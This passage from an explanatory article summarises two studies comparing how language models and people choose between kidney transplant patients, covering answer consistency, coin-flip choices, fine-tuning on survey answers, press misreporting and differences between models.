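In the first study, the models usually agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better candidate or when only age or drinking differed, but they diverged when the attributes conflicted. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health. On pairs that had divided people in earlier research, for many models a patient's dependents or lighter drinking did not make up for a more serious criminal record. The models also gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list. A weighted sum is as poor a fit for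 this behavior as it is for a tiered rule.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The researchers gave each model the same 14 choices 60 times. For the eight models with published figures, between 0.2% and 6.2% of answers went against the model's usual choice, while 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. Less variation is to be expected when one model answers 60 times than when 60 people answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would probably consult one model repeatedly, so the same kind of patient would lose nearly every time, even on questions that divide the public.

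When offered a coin flip, people chose it for about 30% of their answers, but the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still far less often than people. The models also rarely chose statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information" when the researchers offered these instead of the coin.

### What training on human answers fixed

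Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. The 3,960 training answers are a small dataset for a language model but would be a large survey for most hospitals. The table shows how often the models predicted a person's answer when a coin flip was allowed.

| Model | Before training | After training |
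|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 64% |
| Small neural network | – | 67% |

The trained models' preferences on drinking and dependents moved closer to people's, and the models began to flip coins. But more than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip one in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering. A model given the same prompt for two respondents can't predict that one would flip a coin and the other would choose a patient.

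As with the forced choices, a simple decision tree did about as well as the best trained language model. The tree is also easier to audit, so a language model would need a strong advantage elsewhere, such as in interpreting doctors' notes, to be worth using.

Some press reports on the study in September 2026 misdescribed its human participants. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026), apparently about this study, said that chatbots make less nuanced decisions than human doctors. Montor (2026), in *Greffe de rein, l'IA ne tranche pas comme les médecins*, also presented the human group as health professionals. Penn State's announcement of the research by Dickerson and colleagues describes the human group as research participants "with no specified medical training". The study therefore can't show whether AI models and doctors have different priorities.

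### Newer models that prefer a random choice

The second study found almost the opposite behavior. Hosseini and colleagues asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two kidney patients or decide at random. The patients were identical except that one had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked. That patient had stopped and had the same prospects after a transplant as the other.

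In the earlier human study that supplied the questions, 67.6% of answers gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy habit. The models chose at random 82.6% of the time. Models using extended reasoning picked the patient without the habit in 9.4% of cases, compared with 24.7% for models not using extended reasoning.

The models did this because they didn't think responsibility should decide who gets a kidney. They rated their agreement that this would be unfair at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people averaged 3.9. Yet they held the other patient about as responsible for the behavior as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. In their written reasoning, the researchers found, most of the models that considered the patient highly responsible acknowledged it and then set it aside in favor of equal treatment.

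Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the earlier models hardly ever flipped a coin because of the questions they were given. In the second study, the patients had equal medical prospects and differed only on an attribute that most models did not count. The preference for the random option remained whether the researchers worded it as "flip a coin" or in other ways. However, only Llama 3.3 was tested in both studies, so changes in the models may also have contributed.

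The difference between the models and the public doesn't show that the models were wrong, since nobody in the human study had reviewed a policy based on the survey answers. American disability law would also limit a hospital's ability to penalize patients with an alcohol use disorder, so a model that ignores past drinking may be closer to a lawful rule than one trained to imitate the survey.

The models also differed widely from one another. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the unhealthy habit and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern overall, but it gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people. Models without extended reasoning chose the patient without the habit 37.4% of the time if both patients had known the risks and 12.6% of the time if neither had known or had easy access to the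 information, while people's answers hardly changed.

Even within a single model, the effect of smoking could vary by treatment. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose at random between smokers and nonsmokers who needed a kidney or treatment for lung cancer. For a hip replacement, where the question included a note that smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing, it chose the nonsmoker 85% of the time. An auditor who tested it only on kidney patients would have concluded that smoking never affects its choices.
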